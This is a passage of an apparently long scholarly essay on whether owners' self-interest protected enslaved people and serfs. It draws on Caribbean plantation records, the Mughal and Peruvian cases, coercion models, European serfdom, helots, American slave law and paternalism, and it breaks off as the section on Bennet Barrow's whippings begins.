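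Foster Barham had made replacing workers about as expensive for himself as it could be, yet his female workers died faster. This was because a sugar estate had a mill to supply and fields already planted, which the calculation using the £50 price leaves out. On York, another Jamaican plantation, the number of slaves aged 15 to 44 fell from 329 in 1778 to 147 in 1829. Unless an owner accepted a smaller crop, as Jeffries advised, the remaining slaves had to do the work of those who had gone.

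Differences between colonies also complicate the argument from price. The table compares Higman's birth and death rates, averaged over 1817–32 (1817–27 for Antigua and 1816–28 for Trinidad), with the average prices for 1823–30 that commissioners later used to divide the compensation among owners.

| Colony | Average price of a slave | Births per 1,000 a year | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Difference |
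|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antigua | £33 | 23.2 | 25.0 | −1.8 |
| Jamaica | £45 | 23.0 | 25.8 | −2.8 |
| Barbados | £47 | 37.1 | 28.7 | +8.4 |
| Trinidad | £105 | 20.3 | 30.5 | −10.2 |
| Demerara | £115 (all British Guiana) | 20.7 | 31.7 | −11.0 |

Slaves cost most in Trinidad and Demerara, where their numbers fell fastest. Both colonies had fresh, fertile land, which raised the value of keeping a worker alive but also of each extra hour of his labour. They also had more Africans and fewer women than the older colonies. In 1817 only 7 per cent of the slaves in Barbados were African-born, against over half in Trinidad and British Guiana. These differences in population contributed to the decline, so the raw rates of decline exaggerate any difference in treatment.

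Grenada is a closer comparison because its planters bought and sold in the same small market. In 1817 the death rate was 18.9 per thousand on holdings of 11 to 50 slaves and 39.0 on holdings of 201 to 300, the size that suited sugar. It was 29.5 on the few larger holdings. Replacing a dead worker cost about the same on a small farm as on a sugar estate, but sugar planters had more to gain from working people harder. The big estates may also have had more African-born slaves and more disease.

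When labour was scarce, owners even concentrated slaves on sugar estates, where the work was more dangerous but earned the most. In the newer sugar colonies, the share of slaves on these estates rose from 55 per cent in 1810 to 71 per cent in 1830. The economist Gerald Friedman, commenting on Higman, connects this rise with the labour shortage.

Enslaved populations could grow naturally even where they produced sugar. *'Not that of mere accident, but of humane treatment'* (Simon Smith, 2018) studies Grand Sable, an estate in St Vincent where births exceeded deaths, and which defenders of slavery eagerly advertised. Births also exceeded deaths in Barbados as a whole, but planters there put children to work very early. More than 40 per cent of Barbadian slaves were in the fields by the age of nine, compared with 5 per cent in Trinidad. Higman thinks these gangs of children helped planters to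 keep up production while demanding relatively little time from adults. If so, the children whom planters had an interest in keeping alive were soon doing work that adults would otherwise have done.

### The stationary bandit

An owner's interest in keeping slaves alive depended on expecting to be there the next year, and many owners in Jamaica could not count on that. Burnard argues that the high death rate among whites made them fatalistic and contributed to their callous disregard for their slaves. Most plantation slaves in the British Caribbean belonged to absentee owners, who left managers in charge. A manager who might leave or lose his post within a few years had much more reason to care about that year's crop than about a child who would join the field gang in ten years.

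The economist Mancur Olson gave the general argument its best-known form in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything he finds in a village, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A "stationary bandit", who settles down and keeps other bandits out, does better by taking a regular share. The villagers then have a reason to plant, and he has a reason to keep order and even to pay for useful works, since he gets part of any increase in output.

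Suppose, again with invented numbers, that plundering the peasants brings a lord an extra 20 this year but reduces his income by 10 in every later year, because they have eaten their seed corn and sold their oxen. He keeps the land from one year to the next with probability *q*, so his expected loss is 10 × (*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + …), or 10*q*/(1 − *q*). He plunders only if this loss is less than 20, which means *q* must be below two-thirds. A lord with a *q* of exactly two-thirds can expect to hold the land for three years, counting this one. At *q* = 0.9, the expected loss from plundering is 90.

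Peasants are worse off under a lord who knows when he will leave than under one who doesn't. A lord who must leave in December loses nothing by plundering in November, even if he has held the land for thirty years. Inheritance solves this problem if he cares about his heir. Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life and prefer that his son succeed him.

Secure tenure gives a stationary bandit a reason not to ruin his peasants, but not to leave them more than suits him. If they produce 100 units when he takes nothing, and one unit less for each percentage point of output he takes, he gets the most by taking half. They then produce 50 units and keep 25.

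### Mughal revenue-holders

In Mughal India, two kinds of lords had claims on the same land. The jagirdars, or revenue-holders, could be moved elsewhere. The zamindars were local magnates with hereditary rights to a share of the produce, and they often collected the tax from the peasants.

François Bernier, a French physician who lived in India for most of the 1660s, made Olson's argument three centuries before Olson. He imagined holders of land assignments asking why they should spend money on land that the emperor could take away at any moment. They would therefore take all they could from it, even if the peasants starved or fled, and leave behind a wilderness. He also reported that some peasants moved to the territory of a raja, a hereditary prince, because they found less oppression there.

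In *The Agrarian System of Mughal India* (1963), the historian Irfan Habib used Persian administrative records and chronicles to study jagirdars, who held temporary assignments of land revenue. He found that they typically kept an assignment for three or four years at most. Bhimsen, an official who wrote around 1700, complained that the jagirdars' agents had stopped looking after the peasants because they had no hope of keeping the land another year. Habib argued that pressure from these short-term holders drove peasants off the land and into revolts, often led by zamindars (local landholders), and that the revolts helped bring down the empire.

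Other historians doubt that the damage was so widespread. In *The Crisis of Empire in Mughal North India* (1986), Muzaffar Alam found that cultivation and revenue in Awadh and the Punjab had grown by the early eighteenth century, and that many of the zamindars who rebelled there were prosperous. John Richards, in *The Mughal Empire* (1993), also thought the rural economy was growing. Bernier had a motive to exaggerate. He was writing for Colbert, Louis XIV's chief minister, and wanted to show that France would be ruined if its king took all the land, as Bernier wrongly believed the Mughal emperor had done.

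The emperor moved his officers so that none could build up a local following against him, but he was a stationary bandit too, because he would still be taxing each district long after they had gone. His officials therefore set rules for assessment, and hereditary local accountants kept the records, which limited what a jagirdar could take. Bhimsen's complaint suggests that these checks failed in places, though Alam's figures suggest that elsewhere they, or the zamindars, worked well enough for farming to expand.

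Where peasants preferred a hereditary lord, or zamindar, his long tenure was only one possible reason. He might also belong to their caste, and he needed them as fighters. Because empty land was plentiful, he had to treat them well enough to keep them. Even so, zamindars took their own share on top of the tax, and some passed the jagirdar's whole demand on to the villages below them.

### Peru's haciendas

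The economist Melissa Dell provided careful statistical evidence on secure landlords in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). Under the mita, a forced labour system that lasted from 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities made more than 200 Andean communities send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Dell compared places just inside the mita's boundary with exempt places just outside it. Altitude, the main ethnic group and the tribute assessed just before the mita began were similar on both sides, so any sharp difference at the boundary is probably due to the mita.

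Melissa Dell found that the mita, the colonial system of forced mine labour, lowers household consumption today by about 25 per cent and raises the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points. She attributes these effects partly to the scarcity of large landowners in the mita zone. The colonial state discouraged haciendas (large estates passed down in families) there because they competed with the mines for workers. Outside the zone, hacienda owners had secure property and political influence, and they used both to get roads to their estates. Former mita districts still have fewer roads, and more of their people farm only for subsistence.

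This fits Olson's argument well. Families who expected to keep their estates paid for improvements that also helped the people living there. They also had an interest in keeping their workers away from a state that would have used them up. Dell does not suggest the families were trying to make their peasants prosperous.

Her results are much weaker evidence of how hacienda owners treated the people on their land. Comparing communities across the boundary measures the effect of the mita as a whole, including more than two centuries of forced mining. She attributes part of that effect to haciendas, an interpretation supported by the history of landholding and roads. She also measured living standards around 2001–05, decades after Peru's 1969 land reform had broken up the estates. A road built in 1850 to carry wool to market could help a child in 2005 even if the hacienda's owner had flogged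 peasants for leaving without permission. Her comparison is also with communities whose own hold on their land was insecure, and peasants with secure title might have done better than either group.

### People who were not worth keeping

An owner has no financial interest in keeping a worker alive once the worker costs more to maintain than his work is worth. In the books of Worthy Park, a Jamaican plantation, slaves listed as "superannuated" or "hopeless invalids" were valued at a little over £5 each, about 6 per cent of the value of a member of the main field gang, according to figures Friedman takes from the historian Michael Craton. A master guided only by profit would spend no more than that to keep an old man alive. He might still use the man to guard the provision grounds at night, the usual job for the old and weak. At emancipation the commissioners classed some 30,000 people, 4.5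 per cent of the slaves in the British Caribbean, as too old or sick to work. Any support these people received beyond the value of their guarding and weeding must have come from owners with some other motive, or from their own families.

Owners gave even healthy workers only the care that was profitable. Chigoes, fleas that burrow into the feet, crippled many slaves, especially new arrivals, and shoes would have helped. When a House of Lords committee asked the Jamaican planter John Baillie about this, he answered that slaves disliked shoes, that a gang wore them out too fast, and that shoes would not prevent the sores. He had supplied three pairs in all, and none to a field worker. Sheridan found that other owners missed cheap measures that would have been profitable. An estate's agent in Trinidad who ordered cocoa for sick adults and children was surprised that nobody had tried it before,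 since it was nourishing and grew there. After 1807 planters badly wanted babies to live, but few plantations had a proper room for births, an old woman considered unfit for other work usually cut the cord, and newborns kept dying of tetanus.

Owners' self-interest protected surplus workers least. A slaveholder could sell workers he did not need, so they were still worth something to him. But a lord who could not sell his tenants lost nothing when one of them starved if another family was waiting to take over the holding.

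### Adam Smith's "love of domination"

Adam Smith thought masters often preferred giving orders to making money, whereas all these calculations assume they wanted profit above all. In *The Wealth of Nations* he argued that slaves' work is the most expensive of any, because a person who can own nothing has no interest except "to eat as much, and to labour as little as possible". Masters would therefore gain by freeing their slaves and hiring them. But he told his students at Glasgow in 1763 that masters would not do it, and blamed a "love of domination and authority over others" that he feared was natural to mankind. *Slavery, Adam Smith's Economic Vision and the Invisible Hand* (Pack and Dimand 1996) quotes these lectures at length. Smith predicted that this love of domination would keep even the Scottish colliers in bondage for ever, although the coal masters had to pay them more because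 they were bound. His pupil John Millar pointed out that a single coal master who freed his men could hire them more cheaply and undersell all his rivals.

Scholars disagree about why Smith thought masters enjoyed domination. Luban (2012), in *Adam Smith on Vanity, Domination, and History*, reads it as a corrupt way of seeking esteem by standing visibly above other people. Santori (2025), in *Domination vs. Persuasion*, thinks it has almost nothing to do with esteem, and that masters liked getting their way without having to persuade anyone. Neighbours' contempt could have restrained a tyrannical master who wanted admiration, but would have changed little if he simply disliked bargaining with inferiors. Smith's words mostly favour Santori's reading, since he kept returning to the annoyance of having to "bargain and treat" with such people. But he also mentioned "a certain desire of having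 others below one", which supports Luban's.

Smith's economics may have been wrong, at least about sugar. When slavery ended in the British Caribbean, Higman reports, women and children left the field gangs wherever they could, and planters brought in indentured labourers to replace them. Free people would not do gang labour on the old terms, so a sugar planter who kept his slaves may simply have been acting in his own interest. Smith partly conceded this in *The Wealth of Nations*, writing that sugar and tobacco were profitable enough to bear the expense of slaves. He was wrong about the colliers too. Parliament began to free them in 1775 and finished in 1799, and some coal masters supported the first act because bondage was deterring recruits.

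Masters were probably willing to give up some profit for the pleasure of command. Thomas Thistlewood, an overseer in Jamaica, tortured an enslaved man named Derby. This is unlikely to have made Derby work harder, though it may have frightened others into doing so. A planter close to bankruptcy could not have afforded to injure many of his workers, but one with good land and no debts could injure a few every year and still leave his son a fortune.

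## Escape, scarcity and revolt as remaining leverage

Slaves and serfs who had no hope of changing places with their masters could still cost them money by running away, slacking or rebelling. A master could try to prevent this by treating them better or by spending more on guards and dogs.

Few slaves escaped for good. For the American census of 1860, owners reported 803 slaves who had run away during the year and were still missing, about one in 5,000. Short absences were far more common; *Runaway Slaves* (1999), by John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger, estimates at least 50,000 a year. A slave who hid in the woods at harvest time could sometimes get a relative to negotiate his return without a whipping. Masters and governments worked together to make escape harder. The Jamaican maroons, runaways and their descendants who had fought the British from the mountains, kept their freedom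 under treaties of 1739 but had to promise to return new runaways.

### Guns and effort

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model how much force an employer will use. The employer can buy "guns", meaning anything that makes it worse for a worker to refuse him, such as armed guards, a friendly judge or a law against runaways. A worker who refuses ends up with *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is his outside option (what he could get by leaving) and *g* is the harm the guns can do him if he tries to leave. The employer therefore needs to offer him only that much.

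The employer also wants hard work, which he cannot observe directly. The worker chooses his effort, *a*, which is the chance that his task succeeds. Success yields goods worth *Px* (price times quantity), and failure yields nothing. The employer therefore pays a wage for success and punishes failure. To get effort *a*, he has to offer a success wage of

*w* = *ū* − *g* + *c*(*a*) + (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*),

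where *c*(*a*) is what the effort costs the worker and *c*′(*a*) is the rate at which that cost rises with effort.

Each extra unit of guns lowers this wage by one unit, but the employer pays the wage only when the task succeeds. Another unit of guns therefore saves an average of 0.4 if the worker succeeds four times in ten, and 0.8 if he succeeds eight times in ten. Employers who demand more effort therefore buy more guns, which is why economists call effort and coercion complements.

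In the model, an employer buys fewer guns when the worker's outside option improves. The better option raises the wage he must pay when the worker succeeds, which makes effort more expensive. He therefore settles for less effort, and guns then save him less. The worker gains from both the better option and less coercion.

A better outside option reduces coercion only if the worker can slack unseen. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if the employer could dictate effort, the worker's outside option would not affect how much coercion the employer used. The outside option also depends on other employers. A runaway who will probably end up with another coercive master has a poor outside option, so coercion by one master makes it easier for his neighbours to hold their workers.

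The model also implies that a market in slaves makes them worse off, even if it enslaves nobody new. Trade moves slaves to the employers with the most productive land, who can bid the most. These employers use more coercion because they want more effort. A free worker who moves to a more productive employer usually shares in the gains, but a slave does not, because his new owner has no need to attract him. The proof assumes a fixed output price. If trade raised production enough to lower the price, coercion might ease. The steep fall in slave numbers in Trinidad and Demerara, where slave prices were highest, partly fits the prediction.

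The model assumes a legal system that lets employers use force. It measures coercion by the threat, which may be severe even if the employer rarely carries it out. A coerced worker can receive more food or money than a free one and still be worse off, because he works harder than he would choose to.

### When scarce labour helps workers

The Black Death of 1346–53 killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. Labour became scarce across the continent, yet over the next two centuries serfdom declined in the west and tightened in the east.

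The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour encourages serfdom. Where land is plentiful, landowners who compete for free workers have to pay them nearly everything they produce, so landowners gain by tying peasants to the land, provided the government helps. The historian Michael Postan had argued that scarce labour had the opposite effect in England, because empty farms and town workshops gave serfs somewhere to go, which forced lords to ease their terms. In 1976 Robert Brenner rejected both explanations because similar population losses had been followed by opposite results. He thought the outcome depended on class struggle between peasants and lords.

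Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how a scarcity of workers could increase or reduce coercion. Fewer workers produce less, which raises the price of the crop and therefore the value of each worker's effort, so employers use more coercion. But scarcity also raises the wage a runaway could earn in a town or on free land, which leads employers to use less. The result depends on the gap between the value of what a worker produces and that outside wage. If a plague raises the value of a worker's product by 5 and the outside wage by 3, the gap widens and coercion increases. If the outside wage rises by 7 instead, the gap narrows and coercion falls.

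Labor scarcity can also discourage coercion. A lord who has to build a jail and hire guards before he knows how many workers he will have gets less use out of the jail and guards when workers are few.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the Black Death mainly improved workers' outside options in the west, whereas in the east, western demand kept grain prices up and towns were too few and weak to offer much of an escape. They call this explanation plausible but do not test it, and it does not fully answer Brenner. English lords also wanted coercion. In 1351 Parliament tried to hold wages at pre-plague levels, but the law often failed, partly because employers who needed workers hired one another's runaways. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) describes how rulers in serf societies solved this problem for lords by making them return each other's serfs.

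### Bohemian villages and Estonian plagues

Comparisons between countries can hardly test Domar's idea, because countries also differ in laws and politics. Klein and colleagues instead compared 11,336 villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, using a 1757 tax register. The average village owed its lord 27 days of human labour a week. Serfs needed the lord's permission to move, even to another village on his estate. Only 3 to 4 per cent of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, compared with 17 to 19 per cent of western Europeans. Village charters, many of them medieval, set the number and size of farms, so differences between villages in land per household often had centuries-old causes.

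Lords took more forced labour where there was more land per household. A village with 10 per cent more arable land per household owed up to 4 per cent more human labour. With the work of draft animals included, the increase was more than 5 per cent in nearly 95 per cent of villages. The effect was weaker where land was more plentiful, and for human labour it disappeared in the 5 per cent of villages with the most land. These estimates come from 5,199 villages that Klein and colleagues also found in a 1654 register. They used land per household in 1654 to predict land per household in 1757, so that later events affecting both land and labour would not distort the result.

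Some of the extra labour may have been rent for larger holdings. The size of a serf's holding determined his legal class and therefore how much labour he owed, and only full peasants had to send animals. A village with bigger farms would have owed more labour even if its lord had never considered scarcity.

*Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) examines something closer to an experiment in Estonia, where a Baltic German elite ruled Estonian serfs. Plague struck in 1605–06, 1657 and 1710–12, and the last outbreak killed an estimated 57 per cent of the population. Losses on individual manors ranged from none to every serf. Raster found that earlier conditions, such as distance from roads, did not predict which manors in a county would suffer most in the last outbreak.

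The serfs' written contracts recorded how many days a week they owed for each *Haken*, a unit of about six hectares. In 1732 the average was about 27 days. A typical household held a quarter to half a *Haken*, so it had to keep one or two people on the lord's fields all week. Where the population had halved, lords demanded about 4.3 more days per *Haken* than on manors in the same parish whose population had not changed. When Raster used recorded plague deaths to isolate the effect of the plague, the estimate rose to 9.4 days, but with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about half a day to 18 days. (Both figures follow the formula printed in the paper, which divides the people lost by the number who remained. If Raster in fact divided by the earlier population, as is more usual, they would be half as large.)

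The corresponding increases for the two earlier plagues were less than half a day. The evidence for these increases is also weaker, because Raster had to infer deaths from changes in population, and the contracts used for the 1605–06 plague date from about thirty years later.

Raster reports that labour scarcity increased coercion more where serfs had fewer outside options. The abolition of serfdom in 1816–19 legalised moving within the region but left labour dues in force for decades. People who then moved went, on average, to manors that demanded 2.28 fewer days of labour per *Haken*, which suggests how much lords had gained from keeping serfs in place.

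Both studies support Domar for places where serfs could hardly leave. They cannot show why western lords lost the power to stop people from leaving, so Brenner may still be right that politics explains the difference between east and west.

### The Spartans and their helots

People who cannot leave may still be able to fight, as the helots who farmed the Spartans' land sometimes did. Herodotus wrote that seven helots accompanied each Spartan to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. After an earthquake in about 464 BC, many helots rebelled, and those in Messenia held out on a mountain for years before the Spartans let them leave the country.

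Thucydides, an Athenian historian of his city's war with Sparta, reports (4.80) that the Spartans once invited the helots to pick out those who had served best in war, and promised to free them. The Spartans reasoned that the men quickest to claim their freedom would be the most likely to rebel. They selected about 2,000, who put on garlands and went round the temples to celebrate. Soon afterwards the Spartans killed them, and nobody knew how each man had died.

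Historians disagree about whether the massacre of helots happened. Thucydides gave no date, and it is hard to see how an Athenian learned of such a well-kept secret. In a 2004 volume on Spartan society, Annalisa Paradiso argued that the massacre was improbable, and David Harvey defended the story. In the chapter that describes the massacre, Thucydides also says that Sparta sent 700 helots north as heavy infantry, and he later reports that it freed them. A city terrified of its helots seems unlikely to have armed 700 of them, though Thucydides adds that the Spartans were glad of an excuse to send some out of the country.

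The evidence for the krypteia, a Spartan institution for young men, is also uncertain. Plutarch, citing Aristotle, says that magistrates sent young men into the countryside with daggers, where they hid by day and killed helots at night, often choosing the strongest. Aristotle also said that Sparta's chief magistrates declared war on the helots every year so that killing one would not bring religious pollution. But Plutarch wrote some five centuries after Sparta's great age. Plato, who lived much closer to it, has a Spartan describe the krypteia as an endurance test in which young men went barefoot in winter and slept without bedding, with no mention of murder. The killings may have happened only in times of crisis, or later writers may have exaggerated them.

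The Greek historian Myron wrote that Sparta fined masters whose helots grew too robust. Myron sympathised with the Messenians and is not a very reliable source. If he was right, the city's fear of revolt overrode the master's interest in strong workers. Sparta kept Messenia until about 370 BC, when an army from Thebes invaded and freed it.

### Slave law after Haiti and Nat Turner

In August 1791 slaves rebelled in Saint-Domingue, France's richest sugar colony. They won their freedom and defeated the army that Napoleon sent against them, and in 1804 the colony became independent as Haiti. Planters elsewhere could no longer assume that a slave revolt would fail.

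American slaveholders tried to keep news and people from Haiti away from their slaves. Southern states restricted the entry of Black people from the Caribbean, and in 1803 Congress passed a law to help enforce these bans. In 1800 Virginia discovered a revolt planned by an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel, and it hanged about 26 people. Virginia had let owners free slaves with few restrictions, but in 1806 it required newly freed slaves to leave the state within a year. Fear of revolt thus made it harder for generous owners to free their slaves.

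South Carolina went further in 1820 and barred owners from freeing enslaved people without an act of the legislature. Two years later Charleston hanged 35 men for a plot it attributed to Denmark Vesey, a free Black carpenter who had spent time in Saint-Domingue as a boy. The state then ordered free Black sailors jailed while their ships were in port. The historian Michael Johnson argued in 2001 that the court had largely invented the plot. If he was right, white people's fear of revolt was enough to produce both the hangings and the law against the sailors.

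In August 1831 Nat Turner and other slaves revolted in Southampton County, Virginia, and killed about 55 white people in two days. White militias and mobs killed Black people in revenge; estimates range from a few dozen to 200. Patrick Breen, in *The Land Shall Be Deluged in Blood* (2015), argued that local slaveholders tried to stop the mobs and send suspects to court. Virginia compensated owners for slaves its courts condemned, so a trial protected an owner's money even if the slave was convicted.

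After Nat Turner's revolt, Virginia banned Black people, enslaved or free, from preaching in 1832. Other southern states tightened their laws, and Alabama banned teaching slaves to read. Georgia, Louisiana and North Carolina had passed laws against Black literacy before the revolt, though it often gets the blame for all such laws in the South. Those three states were reacting partly to an antislavery pamphlet that David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, had published in 1829.

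These laws fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's idea of guns quite well. They made it harder for slaves to meet, communicate and find free allies, and they spread the cost of preventing revolt over the whole state. They applied even to planters who treated their slaves mildly.

### Freeing the serfs from above

Tsar Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow in 1856 that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to begin abolishing itself from below. In 1861 he freed more than 20 million privately owned serfs.

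Fear of revolt was probably only one of Alexander II's reasons for abolishing serfdom. Russia had just lost the Crimean War, and the historian Alfred Rieber argued that Alexander mainly wanted a modern army with a trained reserve. Serfdom made such a reserve hard to build, because serfs who became soldiers ceased to be serfs, and the government did not want to send large numbers of armed, trained freemen back to the villages. Alexander was also trying to persuade reluctant nobles, so he had reason to stress the danger of waiting.

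Nobles had a great deal of influence over the terms of emancipation. Landlords drafted the charters that set out each village's land and obligations, and the officials who settled disputes were mostly local nobles. Former serfs had to keep providing labour or dues for at least two years, and to pay for their land in instalments over 49 years. In many fertile provinces they got less land than they had farmed before.

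Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen tested whether the reform reduced unrest in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015). They compared disturbances among landlords' former serfs with those among other peasants, such as those on state land, before and after 1861. This comparison helps separate the reform's effect from the effects of bad harvests and other events that touched all peasants. After the reform, disturbances among former serfs rose sharply relative to those among other peasants.

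Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen attribute this partly to disappointment. The state was too weak to carry out the reform without the nobles, who shaped it to suit themselves. The announcement of freedom had also raised peasants' hopes of what they could win by acting together. In April 1861, Anton Petrov, a peasant in the village of Bezdna, told crowds that the tsar had granted them complete freedom and that their landlords were hiding it. Soldiers fired on the crowd, killing at least fifty people, and the authorities later executed Petrov.

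The increase in disturbances after Alexander II abolished serfdom shows that a concession can increase unrest in the short run, which gives a frightened elite another reason to avoid making one. Alexander may still have been right to fear revolt, since keeping serfdom might have led to something worse.

### Who chose between repression and concession

Those who lived off forced labour usually chose repression as long as they had enough force. Concessions were more likely when the people deciding had less to lose. After the Jamaican revolt of 1831–32, the island's authorities executed more than 300 slaves, but Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery. Most members of Parliament owned no slaves, and Parliament would have had to pay for troops if the revolts continued.

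The same division appeared within Virginia. After Turner's revolt, its House of Delegates debated gradual emancipation and rejected a motion in favour of it by 73 votes to 58. Support came mostly from the west of the state, where there were few slaves, and opposition from the plantation counties of the east. Slaveholders in the east had more reason to fear for their lives, but they also had far more property to lose and could rely on the militia and, if necessary, federal troops.

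A ruler who did not depend on forced labour would still support repression if he needed the lords. The Bohemian crown wanted taxes and recruits from the serfs, so it had a reason to limit what landlords took, but it relied on the landlords to collect both. Klein and colleagues report that from 1680 to 1775 the crown repeatedly sent soldiers to put down serf revolts while offering reforms that had little effect.

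More unrest did not necessarily bring peasants more power. In *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018), Paul Castañeda Dower, Finkel, Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger found that in districts where there had been more unrest, peasants got fewer seats in the local assemblies that Russia set up in 1864. The government may have thought it dangerous to share power with people who had shown they could organise. Or frequent unrest may have made smaller concessions credible, because peasants could punish the government for withdrawing them.

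The Baltic nobles are an exception to the pattern, since they voted to free their own serfs after a series of revolts. Raster doubts that their motives were altruistic. The nobles kept the land and the labour dues, and many used their release from obligations to evict peasants.

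## Paternalism among American slaveholders

As southern legislatures passed harsher laws after Nat Turner's revolt, slaveholders increasingly described themselves as fathers to the people they owned. They wrote of a "family, black and white", condemned cruelty, and complained of the burden of feeding and clothing so many dependants. Historians call this outlook paternalism, in which a ruler justifies his power over others as care for them but alone decides what care they are due. If slaveholders took this language seriously, paternalism could have protected slaves even though no planter expected to become one.

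### Genovese's bargain

The American historian Eugene Genovese gave the most influential account of slaveholders' paternalism in *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974). He argued that masters claimed slaves' labour and obedience as a fair return for protection and direction. Slaves had never agreed to this exchange, but when a master said he owed them food, rest and just treatment, they could accuse him of neglecting those duties.

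Slaves used this argument to turn favours into customary rights. Suppose a master lets everyone stop work at noon three Saturdays in a row. They begin to count on the free time, though no court would enforce it. If he then cancels it, they work badly or hide in the woods, and he has to either give it back or punish them for wanting what he gave them. Genovese found slaves claiming holidays, garden plots and visits to husbands and wives on other farms in this way. They also complained to the owner about his overseer, and sometimes got the overseer dismissed.

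The bargain bound both sides, but very unequally, since a master could end it by selling the slave. Genovese also thought that it weakened slaves politically. A slave who protests that his master has been unfair is arguing about how masters should behave, and may not question whether there should be masters at all. Walter Johnson, in *A Nettlesome Classic Turns Twenty-Five* (2001), explains that Genovese applied this even to arson and the killing of overseers, which Genovese saw as quarrels on individual plantations that used up anger that might otherwise have gone into revolution.

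Johnson thinks Genovese didn't need paternalism to explain why slaves in the United States revolted less than slaves in the Caribbean. He argues that they revolted less because whites outnumbered them, they lived scattered over small holdings, and a large country stood ready to crush them. He adds that slaves who resisted in small ways learned whom they could trust, and any conspiracy would have depended on that knowledge. He seems right that the rarity of revolt is poor evidence of consent. But this criticism doesn't refute Genovese's point about customary rights, because people who have submitted only to force can still insist that a master keep his promises.

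### Resident masters and slaves born in the country

Peter Kolchin's comparison of the South with Russia in *Unfree Labor* (1987) suggests why paternalism took hold among American slaveholders. In 1858 about four-fifths of Russia's privately owned serfs belonged to lords who had more than 200 of them, while in the South of 1860 only about a quarter of slaves lived on holdings of fifty or more. Great Russian lords often lived in Moscow or St Petersburg, or served the tsar as officers, and knew most of their serfs only through stewards' reports. The serfs' own village communes divided up the land and the dues. An American master usually lived on his farm, gave orders in person, and might have known some of his slaves since he was a child.

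A lord who never meets his serfs has little need to explain himself to them. A resident master deals every day with people who know him, and Kolchin thought this encouraged him both to look after them and to meddle. American owners interfered in marriage, worship, medicine and the naming of children, which Russian lords mostly left to the village. For the slaves, then, a master's interest in them was a mixed blessing. In The New York Review of Books (2000), the historian George Fredrickson credits Marie Jenkins Schwartz with a related point about children. If a master took charge of a slave child himself, he weakened the authority of the child's parents. (Fredrickson doubts that many masters were so attentive.)

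The slaves' origins mattered too. Congress banned the import of slaves starting in 1808, and by 1860 about 99 percent of slaves had been born in the United States. The slave population grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, almost entirely through births. Master and slave now spoke the same language and often attended the same church, so a slave could quote the master's professed principles back at him. Tocqueville would have expected this likeness to make sympathy easier.

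Charles Colcock Jones, one of the most committed paternalists, lived in a place that only partly fits this explanation. He was a Presbyterian minister who owned plantations in Liberty County, Georgia, and preached to slaves there. Steven Hahn, in The New Republic (2006), writes that planters in the county might own several plantations and spend the fever season elsewhere. Black people outnumbered whites there by about three to one. But masters and slaves had often been in the county for decades, and Jones was at least the third generation of his family to own plantations there. Liberty County did have secure tenure in the sense used earlier, because both sides expected to deal with each other, and with each other's children, for a long time.

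Most of the South was less settled than this. Hahn describes masters and slaves as almost constantly on the move, mainly from the south-east to the new cotton lands of the south-west. In *The Ruling Race* (1982), James Oakes portrays the typical slaveholder as an ambitious man with few slaves, chasing better land. His rank was secure, because no law would enslave a white person, but moving so often left little time for customs that depended on years of acquaintance to form.

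### What owners fed children

The strongest evidence about how paternalistic slaveholders treated their slaves comes from the economist Richard Steckel, who studied the death rates and heights of slave children. *A Dreadful Childhood* (1986) cites an early estimate, from plantation records, of 152.6 deaths in the first year of life per thousand births, and a later one, based on the census, of 182.7. Steckel's own estimate was about 350, partly because owners often failed to list babies who died within days. He estimated that 201 of every thousand who reached their first birthday died before their fifth. At these rates, nearly half of slave children died before the age of five, compared with about a quarter of children in the American population as a whole. By their early twenties, slaves were dying at about the same rate as other Americans their age.

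Height followed the same pattern. Captains who carried slaves along the American coast had to list each person's age and height, to help prove they had not smuggled anyone from Africa. Steckel found that the youngest children on these lists were, on average, shorter than 99 in 100 children of the same age today. Adult men averaged about 67 inches, only an inch or so less than northern white men. *A Peculiar Population* (Steckel 1986) contrasts the "exceedingly poor" nourishment of children with that of workers, who were "remarkably well fed".

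The growth spurt began at about the age when children started regular field work. A typical working hand received half a pound of pork a day along with cornmeal. In their instructions about rations, owners either left young children out or allotted them proportionally less.

A rough calculation suggests why. An extra inch of height added about 1.4 per cent to a slave's price, or $14 for someone who would sell for $1,000. If pork cost 7 cents a pound, feeding a child a quarter of a pound a day between the ages of two and ten would cost about $51. The meat would have to add more than three and a half inches to repay the owner through height alone. It could hardly have added that much, since adult slaves were only about an inch shorter than northern whites. *Optimal Food Allocation in a Slave Economy* (Rees, Komlos, Long and Woitek, 2003) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in which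 an owner who cares only about profit underfeeds children and feeds workers well.

Both calculations probably make owners look more rational than they were, because better food would also have kept some children alive, and a child who survived to fifteen was worth hundreds of dollars. Many of the deaths began before birth. Steckel, in the earlier version of *A Dreadful Childhood* (1985), traces them to heavy work during pregnancy, especially at planting, hoeing and harvest, together with seasonal disease and poor diet. Babies were then fed starchy food soon after birth, in dirty conditions. An owner who kept a pregnant woman hoeing got a little more cotton that season but risked losing a child he would have wanted later. Some of this was ignorance, and owners often blamed mothers for smothering babies in their sleep. But planters could see without medical knowledge that their workers ate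 pork and the workers' children mostly didn't. Owners fed people according to the work they could do that year, which is hard to reconcile with any idea of fatherhood.

### Barrow's whippings

Bennet Barrow, who owned Highland plantation in Louisiana, kept an unusually detailed record of the people he whipped. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments* counts 160 whippings that he gave or ordered during 23 months of 1840 and 1841. Two groups of historians used this record and described his plantation very differently.

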